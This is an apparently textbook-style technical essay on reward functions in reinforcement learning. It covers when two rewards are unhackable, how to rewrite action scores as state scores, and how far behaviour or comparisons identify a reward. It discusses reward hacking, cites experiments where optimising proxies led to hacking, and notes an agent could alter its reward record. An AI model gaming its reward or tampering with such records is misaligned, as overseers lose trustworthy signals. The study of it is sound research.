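Skalse, Howe and colleagues proved that, over the set of all stochastic policies, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank the policies the same way or at least one of them gives every policy the same return.

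The argument is easiest when an agent can pick a policy at random at the start and then stick to it. If two rewards never rank two policies in opposite orders, and neither values all policies equally, they share a best policy and a worst one. Under each reward, any other policy is worth the same as some lottery between those two. If the two rewards give different lotteries, consider a third lottery whose chance of the best policy is halfway between theirs. One reward ranks this third lottery above the policy and the other ranks it below. For constant evasion, the matching lottery has a 40% chance of honesty under the original scores and a 0% chance under the coarse ones, and the policy in the table is the lottery halfway between.

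This argument doesn't carry over directly to policies that choose afresh at every step. In a hallway, tossing a coin once and then always walking left or right differs from tossing a coin before each step. The general proof uses visit counts. If two rewards have different contours through some point, one return rises and the other falls in a wedge between the contours, and some policy has visit counts inside that wedge.

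*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), which is mainly about agents that plan with an inaccurate model of their environment, contains another proof. The proof uses how each return responds to small changes in a policy's action probabilities. Unless the two returns rise fastest in the same direction, some small change raises one and lowers the other. If the directions agree wherever both returns are changing, the two reward functions rank policies the same way.

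The theorem still applies if we consider only good policies. It holds for any set that contains a policy and all small variations on it. The policies within any fixed distance of the optimum form such a set, and so do those that are nearly deterministic. For example, a policy that is honest 90% of the time and otherwise evades returns 9.4 by the original scores and 9 by the coarse ones. A policy that is honest 92% of the time and otherwise lies returns 9.2 by both, so the two sets of scores rank these policies in opposite orders.

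Simplification can work if the agent has only a finite list of policies. Skalse, Howe and colleagues give the example of a robot that decides which of three rooms to clean, where each clean room is truly worth 1. A proxy that leaves out the kitchen never reverses the order of two sets of rooms. A proxy that counts only the attic does, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. But once the robot can act at random, the first proxy also reverses the order of some policies. Always cleaning only the kitchen is worth 1 by the true reward and 0 by the proxy, while cleaning only the attic half the time and nothing otherwise is worth 0.5 by both.

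They also claimed that for any reward and any finite list containing two policies with different visit counts, there is another reward that never disagrees with the first, isn't indifferent and ranks the policies differently. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrects this by adding the condition that the visit counts don't all lie on one line. Without that condition, the claim fails for a list of just two such policies. Any reward that isn't indifferent puts one of them above the other, so a second such reward must either give the same ranking or reverse it, and reversing it would be disagreeing.

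### When the optimiser falls short

A shared best policy is little help if training stops before reaching it. In the earlier example where lying scored 0.9, an assistant that settled into lying got 90% of the maximum return under one reward function and none under the other.

Having the same ranking rules this out, because the two returns are then related by J₂ = aJ₁ + b. A policy that gets 90% of the way from the worst return to the best under one reward also does so under the other.

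The theorem about unhackable rewards relies on a definition that counts any disagreement, however small or unlikely to come up, so the result is less alarming than it may sound. Skalse, Howe and colleagues call the definition "arguably too strict" for this reason. They point out that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way, so it hardly matters that a dishwashing reward would undervalue doing so. They also stress that a hackable pair need not lead to hacking in practice, and cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimising hand-built proxies led to hacking in five of nine settings.

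## Rewriting an action score as a state score

The assistant's reward scores its answers. A designer may want a reward that scores states instead, perhaps because a program only accepts rewards of the form R(s). Because there is only one state, the designer must first expand it to include some information about the answers.

### Adding a record to the state

Suppose the agent takes action a in state s and arrives in s'. Its augmented state is then

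x' = (s, a, s')

The first two entries record the agent's last step, and the third is its current position. The record is blank at the start, before the agent has taken a step, and each new step overwrites it. If the agent takes action a' in s', its augmented state becomes (s', a', s'') with the same probability τ(s''|s',a') as before. Augmented states with any other record have probability zero.

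The new score, ρ, can be read off the record:

ρ(x') = R(s,a), with ρ = 0 for a blank record

The assistant now has four states, because its record can be blank, honest, evasive or lie. Their scores are 0, 1, 0.4 and 0.

The number of augmented states grows quickly with the size of the problem. A robot that can make 4 moves on a grid of 100 squares has up to 100 × 4 × 100 = 40,000 augmented states, plus those with a blank record. If each move has only one possible outcome from each square, only 400 of the 40,000 can occur, and the designer can drop the rest.

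The record can often be shorter. In the *Equivalence* part of their paper on planning with history-dependent rewards, Thiébaux and colleagues (2006) add just enough information to the state that the reward no longer depends on anything earlier. For example, to reward an agent only the first time it achieves a goal, they add one bit recording whether it has already done so. For ρ, storing the number R(s,a) would be enough.

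A state score of this kind still depends on what the agent did. For example, the courier's original reward is 0.8 for choosing the fast road. After the rewrite, the courier gets 0.8 for being in a state that records this choice, whether the parcel arrived on time or late. The augmented state includes the delivery outcome, but ρ does not depend on it.

### Three rewards on the same states

R and ρ can't be compared yet, because R takes a state and an action of the original MDP, while ρ takes a state of the augmented MDP. Scaling, shaping or redistribution can turn one reward into another only when both take the same inputs.

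The two MDPs also have different sets of policies. In the original MDP, a policy for the assistant consists of three probabilities, one for each answer. In the augmented MDP, it consists of three probabilities for each of four states, so the assistant can behave differently after a lie than after an honest answer. We can compare the two rewards' rankings and optima only once both rewards apply to the same set of policies.

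The solution is to use R on the augmented states too, where its value doesn't depend on the record. We also have to decide when the agent receives ρ. According to a Princeton University course sheet, the agent usually receives a reward R(s,a) when it executes the action and a reward R(s,a,s') when it reaches the next state. A reward R(s) can instead be for the state the agent currently occupies, as in Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. *Reinforcement Learning Exercises* (Busa, 2017) quotes the Bellman equation that shows this.

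This gives three rewards to compare. For a move from x to x', where s is the agent's position in x and a is its action, they are:

- **Reward A** scores the action itself: A(x,a,x') = R(s,a).
- **Reward B** pays for the record on arrival in the new state: B(x,a,x') = ρ(x').
- **Reward C** pays for the record one step later, while the agent occupies that state: C(x,a,x') = ρ(x).

A and B belong to the same time step, so they have the same discount. C pays for the same action a full step later. Suppose the assistant is honest, then evades, then lies, and is honest from then on:

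| Step | Current record | Answer | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Blank | Honest | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | Honest | Evasive | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 2 | Evasive | Lie | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 3 | Lie | Honest | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 onwards | Honest | Honest | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At step 2, the assistant lies and C gives a reward of 0.4, because the record still shows the evasion. Without the record in the state, C would depend on the history, since the same answer in the same original state could earn 0, 0.4 or 1. C therefore needs the augmented states, while B could be defined without them because it equals R(s,a) on every possible move.

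### From A to B

If the agent moves from x to x' by taking action a in s, the record in x' shows s and a, so

B(x,a,x') = ρ(x') = R(s,a) = A(x,a,x')

The two rewards can differ only when the record is false. If the assistant lies and arrives in the state whose record is "honest", A gives 0 and B gives 1, but this transition has probability zero. The assistant's augmented MDP has 4 × 3 × 4 = 48 combinations of state, answer and next state. Only 12 of them can happen, and A and B agree on all 12. They disagree on 32 of the other 36.

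Successor redistribution therefore links the two rewards:

E[B(x,a,X')] = R(s,a) = E[A(x,a,X')]

Unlike the courier's redistribution, which changed what each delivery earned, this one moves no reward between possible next states, so every trajectory that can happen has the same return under both. The run in the table returns

1 + 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.81 × 0 + 0.729 × 10 = 8.65

under both rewards, where the 10 is the value of being honest from step 3 onwards.

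### From B to C

To turn B into C, multiply it by γ and add potential shaping with the potential Φ = −ρ:

γB(x,a,x') + γΦ(x') − Φ(x) = γρ(x') − γρ(x') + ρ(x) = ρ(x) = C(x,a,x')

The potential cancels the reward for the new record and adds a reward for the old one. At step 1 in the table, B's reward is 0.4, which scaling reduces to 0.36. The shaping term is 0.9 × (−0.4) − (−1) = 0.64. Adding this to 0.36 gives 1, which is C's reward.

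Shaping lowers every return by the potential of the starting state, which is zero here because a blank record scores zero. Therefore

G_C = γG_B = γG_A

on every trajectory that can happen, provided the process never ends. The same result follows from the timing, since C pays the same scores as A in the same order, each one step later, and a delay of one step multiplies each payment by γ.

| Policy | Return under A | Return under B | Return under C |
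|---|---|---|---|
| Always honest | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Always evasive | 4 | 4 | 3.6 |
| Always lie | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The mixed run returns 0.9 + 0.81 × 0.4 + 0.6561 × 10 = 7.785 under C, which is 0.9 × 8.65.

If a blank record scored 5 instead of 0, every return under C would be 5 higher. The ranking would stay the same, but the returns would no longer be proportional to those under A. Skalse and colleagues prove that one reward returns c times as much as another on every possible trajectory if and only if three changes turn the second into the first: scaling by c, shaping with a potential that is zero in the initial states, and any change to transitions the agent can never make. For A and C, c is 0.9.

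C may look like a strange way to encourage honesty, since the reward at each step doesn't depend on the answer the assistant gives at that step. The answer matters through the next state. Suppose the last answer was evasive and the assistant will be honest from the next step on. C pays 0.4 now whatever it does, and its answer determines the rest:

| Next answer | Q* under C | Advantage under C | Advantage under A |
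|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 9.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Evasive | 8.86 | −0.54 | −0.6 |
| Lie | 8.5 | −0.9 | −1 |

The 0.4 appears in all three Q-values, so it cancels out of the advantages, which are 0.9 times those under A. An agent that already knows its Q-values would choose the same answer under A or C. An agent that has to learn them receives the score for each answer one step later under C, which can affect how quickly it learns.

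### Which kinds of sameness hold

The two links give the following verdicts for a process that never ends and a discount factor above zero:

| Criterion | A and B | B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Equal return on every possible trajectory | Yes | No, C returns γ times as much |
| Same ranking of policies | Yes | Yes |
| Same optimum | Yes | Yes |
| Same ranking under all dynamics on the augmented states | No, the record must be faithful | Yes |

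An example for the last criterion is a faulty recorder that writes "honest" after every answer. B then returns 10 for every policy and C returns 9, so all policies tie under each reward. Under A, constant honesty, evasion and lying still return 10, 4 and 0.

B and C always agree because the equation relating them holds for every pair of augmented states, including pairs that the original dynamics never connect. A and B agree only when ρ(x') equals R(s,a), so they can differ if the recorder breaks or the agent can alter the record.

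We need the faulty recorder to justify the "no" in the table, because showing that A and B differ by more than shaping and scaling would not be enough. Skalse and Abate prove that these two changes are the only ones that preserve all preferences between probability distributions over trajectories with the same starting state. But some of those distributions can't come from any policy in any environment, so two rewards can rank those distributions differently and still rank all policies the same way under all dynamics.

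In one example, the reward is 1 when action a₁ in state s₁ leads back to s₁, 0.5 when it leads to s₂, and zero everywhere else. A second reward swaps the 1 and the 0.5. Shaping and scaling can't turn one reward into the other. But if s₁ and s₂ are the only states, a policy's expected return under either reward is the expected discounted number of times it takes a₁ in s₁, multiplied by an average reward between 0.5 and 1. The policy doesn't affect that average, so both rewards rank policies by this discounted count for any transition probabilities.

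The link between B and C also holds when the discount factor changes, because neither is defined using γ. At γ = 0.8, C equals 0.8B plus a shaping term built with γ = 0.8 and the same potential, −ρ. Shaping usually doesn't preserve equivalence under such a change, because a term γΦ(s') − Φ(s) built with γ = 0.9 no longer cancels in an MDP with γ = 0.8.

### Policies that react to the record

The augmented MDP has policies that the original doesn't. For example, the assistant could lie whenever its last answer was honest and otherwise be honest. It would then alternate between honesty and lying, starting with honesty, for a return under A of

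1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … = 1/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.26

The original MDP has only one state, and a policy can depend only on the current state, so no policy alternates like this. An agent could still alternate by remembering its last answer, but its policy would then be history-dependent.

Thiébaux and colleagues prove that each sequence of original states matches exactly one sequence of their expanded states, with the same probabilities and rewards. A policy on the expanded states therefore matches a history-dependent policy on the original states, with the same value. Their histories contain only states, while rewriting an action score requires histories of states and actions. The same pairing still works because a sequence of states and actions determines the record at each step.

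Under A, the record affects neither the reward for the next action nor where that action leads, so the extra policies can't achieve any expected return that was unavailable before. An optimal agent therefore gains nothing by looking at the record. For example, the alternating assistant has discounted counts of about 5.26 honest answers and 4.74 lies. An assistant that ignores the record and is honest with probability 0.526 at every step has the same expected discounted counts, and so the same expected return.

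In any finite discounted MDP, every history-dependent policy has the same visit counts as some ordinary policy. The ranking on the augmented states is therefore the original ranking with more policies tied at each level, and A, B and C all agree on this ranking.

### When the last action goes unscored

C always gives reward one step late, which causes a problem if the process ends. Suppose the assistant gives three answers and then stops. Its last answer is recorded in the terminal state, but a terminal state normally gives no reward.

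| Three answers | Return under A and B | Return under C |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, honest, honest | 2.71 | 1.71 |
| Honest, honest, lie | 1.9 | 1.71 |

Under C, the last answer doesn't affect the score, so ending with a lie scores the same as being honest throughout. If the assistant gives only one answer, its score under C is zero for any of the three.

C can also reverse a preference. Suppose the robot that gets −1 at every step until it leaves a building is three steps from the door, but can also leave at once by smashing a window, for a reward of −5. Under A, the door returns −2.71 and the window −5, so the robot should use the door. Under C, the door returns 0 − 0.9 − 0.81 = −1.71. The window returns 0 because the episode ends before the robot receives the −5, so the robot should smash the window.

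After N steps, the return under C is

G_C = γG_A − γ^N ρ(x_N)

where x_N is the final state. The second term is the leftover that Grześ found in ordinary shaping, which requires the potential to be zero wherever an episode ends. C uses the potential −ρ in every state, so it breaks this rule whenever the last action has a non-zero score.

Setting the terminal potential to zero fixes C by adding γρ(x_N) to the reward for the last move. The return for three honest answers is then 2.439 (0.9 × 2.71), while the return for ending with a lie is still 1.71 (0.9 × 1.9). The robot's returns become −2.439 for the door and −4.5 for the window, so the door is better again. Letting the agent spend one more step in the final state and collect ρ there also works.

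The same gap appears when a training program cuts off an episode after a fixed number of steps, but the gap may be tiny if the episode is long. With γ = 0.9 and 100 steps, discounting would have multiplied the last score by less than 0.00003.

### When only the present counts

The other failure occurs when γ = 0, so that only the immediate reward counts. A and B still give rewards of 1, 0.4 and 0 for the three answers, so honesty is best. C rewards the previous answer, which the assistant can no longer change, so every answer has the same return under C and every policy is optimal.

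This doesn't contradict the link between B and C, because the multiplier γ is no longer positive. Skalse and colleagues rule this case out by assuming in their proofs that the discount factor is strictly between 0 and 1. If γ is small but positive, the ranking stays the same but the gaps are smaller. At γ = 0.1, constant honesty returns about 1.11 under A and 0.11 under C, while constant lying returns 0 under both.

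### The textbook conversion

A related exercise in Russell and Norvig's textbook is to turn an MDP with reward R(s,a,s') into one with reward R(s,a), and then an MDP with reward R(s,a) into one with reward R(s), without changing the optimal policies in either step.

Busa answers the first part by inserting an intermediate state into every transition. When the agent takes action a in s, it first enters a state called pre(s,a,s'), with the probability that s' had in the original MDP. Only one action is available there, and it always leads to s'. The agent receives reward only in these intermediate states.

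Each original step now takes two steps, so the discount factor has to change. If it becomes √γ, two steps discount by √γ × √γ = γ, as one step did before. The reward also arrives one short step late, which would multiply it by √γ, so Busa divides it by √γ in advance. The value of an ordinary state is then

U(s) = max E[√γ × (R(s,a,S')/√γ + √γ U(S'))] = max E[R(s,a,S') + γU(S')]

where the maximum is over actions a. This is the Bellman equation of the original MDP, so each ordinary state keeps its value and its optimal actions.

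Busa says that the second part follows the same principle and omits the computation, but his answer to the first part already solves it. The reward is zero in ordinary states, and each intermediate state allows only one action, so the reward depends only on the state. If the original reward is R(s,a), one intermediate state for each state-action pair is enough, and the random move to s' can happen when the agent leaves that intermediate state.

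The assistant needs three intermediate states, one for each answer. Its discount factor becomes √0.9 ≈ 0.949, and dividing its rewards by this number gives about 1.054 for honesty, 0.422 for evasion and 0 for a lie. The first honest answer then contributes 0.949 × 1.054 = 1 to the return and the second contributes 0.9, so constant honesty still returns 10. Without the division, the returns would be about 9.49, 3.79 and 0 instead of 10, 4 and 0. The ranking would be the same, so the division is only necessary if the values have to match exactly.

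The new MDP has different states and a different discount factor, so scaling, shaping and redistribution can't directly relate its reward to the old reward. We can still compare the two rewards by matching each policy in the old MDP with one in the new MDP, because the agent makes real choices only in ordinary states, where it has the same options as before. Matching policies earn the same return, so the conversion preserves the ranking of all policies, including which are optimal.

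An augmented state still contains the record of the last action when the agent makes its next choice, which makes new policies possible. Busa's conversion puts the record in an intermediate state, which the agent has left by the time it chooses again, so the agent can't react to it. The drawback is that the new MDP has twice as many steps.

The conversion also handles the end of an episode correctly, because the agent passes through an intermediate state before the terminal one. Two honest answers and a lie return 1.9, and three honest answers return 2.71, as they do under A. But the conversion fails at γ = 0, where the scale factor 1/√γ is undefined. No finite reward in the intermediate state could fix this, because the agent gives no weight to rewards after its current step.

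## What behaviour and comparisons reveal about a reward

The comparisons so far assume that someone has written both rewards down, but often nobody has. Inverse reinforcement learning estimates a reward from an agent's behaviour, and other methods start from people's judgements about which of two behaviours is better.

A data source and an application, such as computing an optimal policy, are both functions of the reward. Each function groups together rewards that give the same output, and Skalse and colleagues call this grouping the function's *invariance partition*. The data suffice for the application when every group in the data source's partition fits inside a single group in the application's partition.

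Suppose a reward function scores honesty 1, evasion 0.4 and lying 0. A learner who sees only that honesty is the assistant's best answer can't tell these scores from ones that give evasion 0 and lying 0.4. The learner knows enough to choose the best answer, but not to rank evasion against lying.

Anything computed from the data is at least as ambiguous about the reward as the data itself. For example, successor redistribution doesn't change the Q-function, so no policy computed from the Q-function can reveal it either.

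### Watching an agent act

An optimal agent's behaviour reveals little about its reward function. If the agent takes every optimal action some of the time, its policy determines the reward up to optimality-preserving transformations, which keep the same actions optimal but may change everything else. If the agent might never take some optimal actions, its policy reveals even less, and a reward of zero everywhere is then consistent with any behaviour.

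An agent that makes mistakes can reveal more. A *Boltzmann-rational* policy takes better actions more often:

π(a|s) = exp(βA\*(s,a)) / Σ exp(βA\*(s,a'))

The sum is over all actions a', and a larger β means fewer mistakes. With β = 1 and advantages of 0, −0.6 and −1, the assistant answers honestly 52% of the time, evades 29% of the time and lies 19% of the time. The logarithm of 52/29 is about 0.6, which is the difference between the first two advantages.

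A *maximum-causal-entropy* policy maximises the expected return plus a bonus for randomness, equal to 1/β times the entropy of the agent's choice at each step. The result has a similar form:

π(a|s) = exp(βQ_soft(s,a)) / Σ exp(βQ_soft(s,a'))

Q_soft(s,a) = E[R(s,a,S') + (γ/β) log Σ exp(βQ_soft(S',a'))]

In the first model, the agent values each action as if all its later choices will be optimal, while in the second it allows for randomness in those choices. The assistant behaves the same way under both models because its answer doesn't affect what it faces next.

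Skalse and colleagues proved that, for a known β, either kind of policy determines the reward up to shaping and redistribution. If β is unknown, the reward's scale is also undetermined, because doubling the reward and halving β leaves the behaviour unchanged.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give a formula for every action-scored reward that fits a maximum-causal-entropy policy:

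R(s,a) = (1/β) log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(S')]

Here v can be any function of states, and it is the agent's value function, with the bonus included. With v = 0, the assistant's behaviour gives scores of −0.65, −1.25 and −1.65. With v = 16.5, it gives 1, 0.4 and 0. One number per state stays free because, with n states and k actions, the reward has nk entries, but the policy has only n(k − 1) independent probabilities, since those in each state must add up to 1.

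Economists met the same problem in dynamic discrete choice, the study of people who make a series of connected decisions. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) compares the two literatures. A common remedy is a rule that picks one reward from the group. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) picks the logarithm of the policy, which for the assistant is the choice v = 0. Such a rule makes the answer unique but no more likely to be the true reward. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to infinite sets of states and actions, where behaviour still does not determine the shaping or the rewards for situations that the agent has no chance of meeting.

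Mistakes help identify the reward only if they depend on it. If the assistant gave its best answer 90% of the time and otherwise chose between the other two by tossing a coin, its behaviour would reveal only which answer is best.

### Returns and comparisons

A learner may also see the exact return of each trajectory. Shaping subtracts the potential of the initial state from every return, so the returns distinguish the shaped reward from the original unless that potential is zero.

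More often, people compare two trajectories and say which is better. A standard model of their errors is

P(choose trajectory 2) = exp(βG₂) / (exp(βG₁) + exp(βG₂))

With unlimited data, the learner knows this probability exactly and can solve for the difference between the returns, G₂ − G₁. Only a constant added to every return stays hidden. Comparing fragments, which are trajectories cut short, removes even that. An empty fragment has a return of zero, so comparing it with a single step gives

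R(s,a,s') = (1/β) log(P/(1 − P))

where P is the probability of choosing the step. With β = 1, people would choose one honest answer over nothing 73% of the time, and log(0.73/0.27) is about 1.

Noiseless comparisons reveal only the order of outcomes, which can be too little even to find the best policy. Suppose a courier makes one delivery, worth 1 if it is on time, m if it is late and 0 if the parcel is lost. Taking the safe road always makes the delivery late, while taking the fast road gives an even chance of arriving on time or losing the parcel. The courier should take the fast road if m is 0.4 and the safe road if m is 0.9, but a noiseless judge ranks the three outcomes the same way in both cases. A noisy judge with β = 1 prefers on time to late 65% of the time in the first case and 52% in the second, so m can be worked out from how often the judge prefers on time.

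Ranking longer fragments sometimes makes up for this. A reliable judge of the assistant would rank an evasion now below an honest answer after eight lies (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43) but above an honest answer after nine (0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39). Further comparisons could determine the score for evasion to any precision, but only relative to the score for honesty.

A reliable judge can also compare lotteries over trajectories. These preferences determine the return up to a positive affine transformation, by von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.

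In the table, c is any positive number, k is any number, and β is known wherever there is noise.

| Data | What stays open in general | Scores that fit the assistant's data |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal behaviour | Optimality-preserving transformations | Any with honesty highest |
| Boltzmann-rational or maximum-causal-entropy behaviour | Shaping and redistribution | 1 + k, 0.4 + k, k |
| Exact returns | Shaping with zero initial potential, unreachable transitions | 1, 0.4, 0 |
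| Noisy comparisons of trajectories | Shaping with equal potential in all initial states, unreachable transitions | 1 + k, 0.4 + k, k |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Impossible transitions | 1, 0.4, 0 |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | Impossible transitions and at least scaling; in some MDPs, any change that keeps the order of rewards and keeps zero at zero | c, 0.4c, 0 |
| Preferences between lotteries | Shaping with equal potential in all initial states, scaling, unreachable transitions | c + k, 0.4c + k, k |

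Skalse and colleagues prove that noiseless comparisons of whole trajectories stay the same under potential shaping that gives every initial state the same potential, positive scaling of the reward, and changes to the rewards of unreachable transitions. In some MDPs, other changes to the reward also leave the comparisons the same.

Every source in the table except optimal behaviour and noiseless comparisons determines the ranking of all policies in the environment the data came from. These results assume unlimited data and a correct model of the noise. For example, if a judge errs 10% of the time regardless of how far apart the two returns are, the judge's comparisons reveal only the order of the returns.

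None of the sources in the table can distinguish reward A, which scores the assistant's action, from reward B, which scores the record on arrival in the next state. The two rewards agree on every possible transition, and none of the sources constrains the rewards for impossible ones.

Reward C, which arrives one step later than A, is easier to detect. Its returns are 0.9 times as large, so with β = 1 the assistant would be honest 50% of the time instead of 52%. An observer who didn't know β would attribute this to slightly more noise, but comparing fragments distinguishes C from A. Starting from a blank record, one honest answer scores higher than one lie under A, but the two tie under C because neither has been rewarded yet.

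### Assuming that only the state and action matter

A learner who assumes that the reward has the form R(s,a) has fewer candidate reward functions to choose from. Such a reward does not depend on the next state, so it cannot be redistributed among next states, and the Q-function determines it exactly.

The assistant's augmented MDP has four states and three actions. If the reward depends only on the state and action, it consists of 12 numbers, and the Q-function determines them all. If the reward can also depend on the next state, it consists of 48 numbers. The Q-function then determines only the 12 for possible transitions, and the other 36 can take any value. Rewriting an action score as a reward on transitions therefore enlarges the set of rewards consistent with the same data.

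Skalse and colleagues point out that if a reward can't depend on the next state, many shaped rewards are ruled out, because the shaping term usually does depend on it. They conclude that Boltzmann-rational behaviour and noisy comparisons of trajectories then leave the same ambiguity about the reward. But this can fail if an action has several possible next states, because averaging the shaping term over them gives a shaped reward that doesn't depend on which one occurs.

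For example, the courier's fast road leads to an on-time arrival with probability 0.8. If that arrival has a potential of 5 and everything else has a potential of 0, the averaged term adds 0.9 × 0.8 × 5 = 3.6 for taking the road and subtracts 5 from whatever the courier does after arriving on time. After discounting, these cancel in expectation, so the courier's behaviour stays the same. But comparisons of trips could detect the change, because an on-time trip loses 0.9 (3.6 − 0.9 × 5 = −0.9) and a late one gains 3.6.

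### Watching in more than one environment

Another way to narrow the set of possible rewards is to watch agents with the same reward in different environments. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) let the learner design the environments, assuming that the reward depends only on the state and that the agent is optimal. They show that well-chosen environments remove *experimental* ambiguity, which arises because one environment offers too few choices. No experiment can remove *representational* ambiguity, which comes from the units of the reward, such as its scale and an added constant.

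The number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of states and ε is the error allowed. Binary search makes this plausible. If the worst state scores 0 and the best scores 1, the agent's choice between another state and an even gamble on the worst and best shows whether that state scores above or below 1/2. The next environment can halve the range again, and ten rounds narrow it to less than a thousandth. One environment can test many states at once.

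This wouldn't work for every reward that scores actions. As in an earlier example, lowering a disastrous action's reward from −1,000 to −1,001 may not change the best choice in any environment, because the agent can always refuse the action. With a reward that scores states, an experimenter can design an environment where the agent has to risk ending up in a given state.

Changing the dynamics can also distinguish A from B. If an experimenter installed the faulty recorder from the earlier example, honesty would still be best under A, but all answers would be equally good under B.

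Cao and colleagues proved that two environments are enough to recover a reward up to a constant when two maximum-causal-entropy agents share the same action-scored reward but have different discount factors or sufficiently different dynamics. A single agent's choices depend on both its immediate reward and the reward it expects later, and observing a second agent helps to separate the two.

Suppose two students choose each evening between studying and going to a party. Studying changes each student's reward by y tonight and by x tomorrow, with no later effects, and β is 1. The log-odds of studying are then y + γx. A patient student with γ = 0.9 studies 69% of the time (log-odds 0.8), and an impatient one with γ = 0.5 studies half the time (log-odds 0). Subtracting gives 0.4x = 0.8, so x = 2 and y = −1, which means that both students dislike studying but value its results.

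With finite data, the precision of the estimate of x depends heavily on how different the agents are. After 10,000 evenings with each student, the standard error of x is about 0.07. If the second student's discount factor were 0.89 instead of 0.5, the standard error would be about 3, which is larger than x itself. Cao and colleagues note more generally that small errors in the estimated policies can become large errors in the reward when the two agents' equations are nearly the same.

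Their condition for "sufficiently different" is hard to check directly. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned it into a test on a matrix built from the transition probabilities and discount factors. With n states there are 2n unknown values, n for each agent, and the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the matrix has rank 2n − 1. In 100 randomly generated pairs of environments with 18 states, the rank was always 35, so the reward was identifiable up to a constant in every pair. When the transition probabilities are only estimates, the test needs a safety margin, and quartering the estimation error takes about 16 times as many samples.

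Rolland and colleagues also proved that no number of experts is enough to identify the reward if part of the state evolves on its own, like the weather. A farmer who got an extra 5 on every sunny day would make the same choices as before. In their model of a firm's investment, random shocks to productivity evolve this way, and the matrix had rank 552 when identification needed 799. Assuming that the reward was a weighted sum of output, capital and investment made it identifiable, including its constant. This is a strong assumption, but a firm's accounts list all three quantities.

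Observing one agent can sometimes reveal as much about a reward as observing several. Kim and colleagues showed in 2021 that a single agent with a deadline can reveal its reward up to a constant if the reward doesn't change over time, and Cao and colleagues extended the result to environments with random outcomes. The agent's behaviour changes as the deadline approaches, so each stage provides new equations for the reward. The method fails if the environment runs in a strict cycle. For example, if day and night alternate and the discount factor γ is 0.9, adding 9 to every daytime reward and subtracting 10 from every night-time reward doesn't change any of the agent's choices.

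Rewards are harder to infer in games because each player's behaviour depends on the others'. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) finds that exact recovery can be impossible when the learner sees only one fixed pair of policies. It instead aims to recover a reward that leads to nearly the same best responses, but shows that one fixed pair may not be enough for this either.

### When the agent may be irrational

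All these results assume a known link between reward and behaviour. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. It models a person as a reward R and a *planner* p, which turns any reward into a policy and contains all the person's biases. The observer knows the policy π and looks for pairs (p, R) with p(R) = π.

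Every reward belongs to some such pair, because a planner could ignore the reward and always produce π. Simplicity might seem to rule out such cheats, but Armstrong and Mindermann list three that are about as simple as any explanation can be. Applied to an assistant that is always honest, they are:

- It wants nothing and is honest by fixed habit.
- It gets 1 for doing whatever it in fact does, and is perfectly rational.
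- It gets −1 for doing whatever it in fact does, and is perfectly anti-rational.

The second is an action-scored reward that copies the behaviour without explaining it. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the pair. Each cheat takes only a few more lines of code than the policy itself, and no explanation can be much shorter than the policy it has to produce.

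They also show that if (p, R) fits the behaviour, so does the pair with both parts negated, and its description is almost the same length. In the Boltzmann formula, for example, scores of −1, −0.4 and 0 with β = −1 produce the same 52%, 29% and 19% as the original scores with β = 1. Observing the agent in more environments may not help, because the negated pair can match the original in each of them.

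The remaining step is to show that a sensible account of a human is longer than the cheats. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is, arguing that it must specify every bias in detail, such as why thinking of an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

One objection is that the same argument would count against using simplicity to choose between theories in physics. Scientists do this even though physics has a similar cheat, the theory that "everything happens exactly as it did". A sensible account of a person may be long, but so is any program that reproduces human behaviour. If people really do act by pursuing goals imperfectly, the shortest such program could be one that describes their goals and imperfections, and the cheats would be slightly longer.

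This is a fair criticism of the conjecture, but it doesn't address the negated pair. Replacing "maximise" with "minimise" and reversing the scores adds almost no length to a program, so simplicity gives little reason to conclude that someone loves honesty rather than that they hate it and are terrible at avoiding it. The problem is also easier in physics, where a theory only has to predict events. The two descriptions of the person predict the same behaviour but differ on what would count as helping them.

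Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need *normative assumptions* about what people value or what counts as a mistake. Observation alone can't supply these assumptions. People evidently share some of them, since they often agree about each other's mistakes. The post *Normative assumptions* suggests regret as one source, because someone who says "I shouldn't have done that" is probably reporting a failure to get what they wanted.

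In most practical work, researchers assume that people are roughly rational, then try to model the exceptions. Skalse and Abate cite 2021 experiments by Chan and colleagues in which a wrong model of behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward and a more accurate model reduced them.

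## Measuring the distance between two rewards

To say that a wrong model of behaviour causes a large error in an inferred reward, we need a way to measure the error. The L₂ distance is a poor measure, although it is the obvious one. It treats each reward function as a list of numbers and takes the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the two lists. Multiplying the assistant's scores of 1, 0.4 and 0 by 100 doesn't change how they rank policies, but the L₂ distance between the original and multiplied scores is about 107. The scores 0.01, 0.004 and 0 are only about 0.02 away from −0.01, −0.004 and 0, although the first set favours honesty and the second favours lying.

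Researchers more often train a policy on the inferred reward and check how well the policy scores on the true one. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, call this the rollout method and argue that it can reject a correct reward because the training failed, or accept a wrong one because its mistakes concern choices that don't come up in the test. For example, a reward that swaps the scores for evasion and lying can pass if the assistant trained on it is honest throughout the test.

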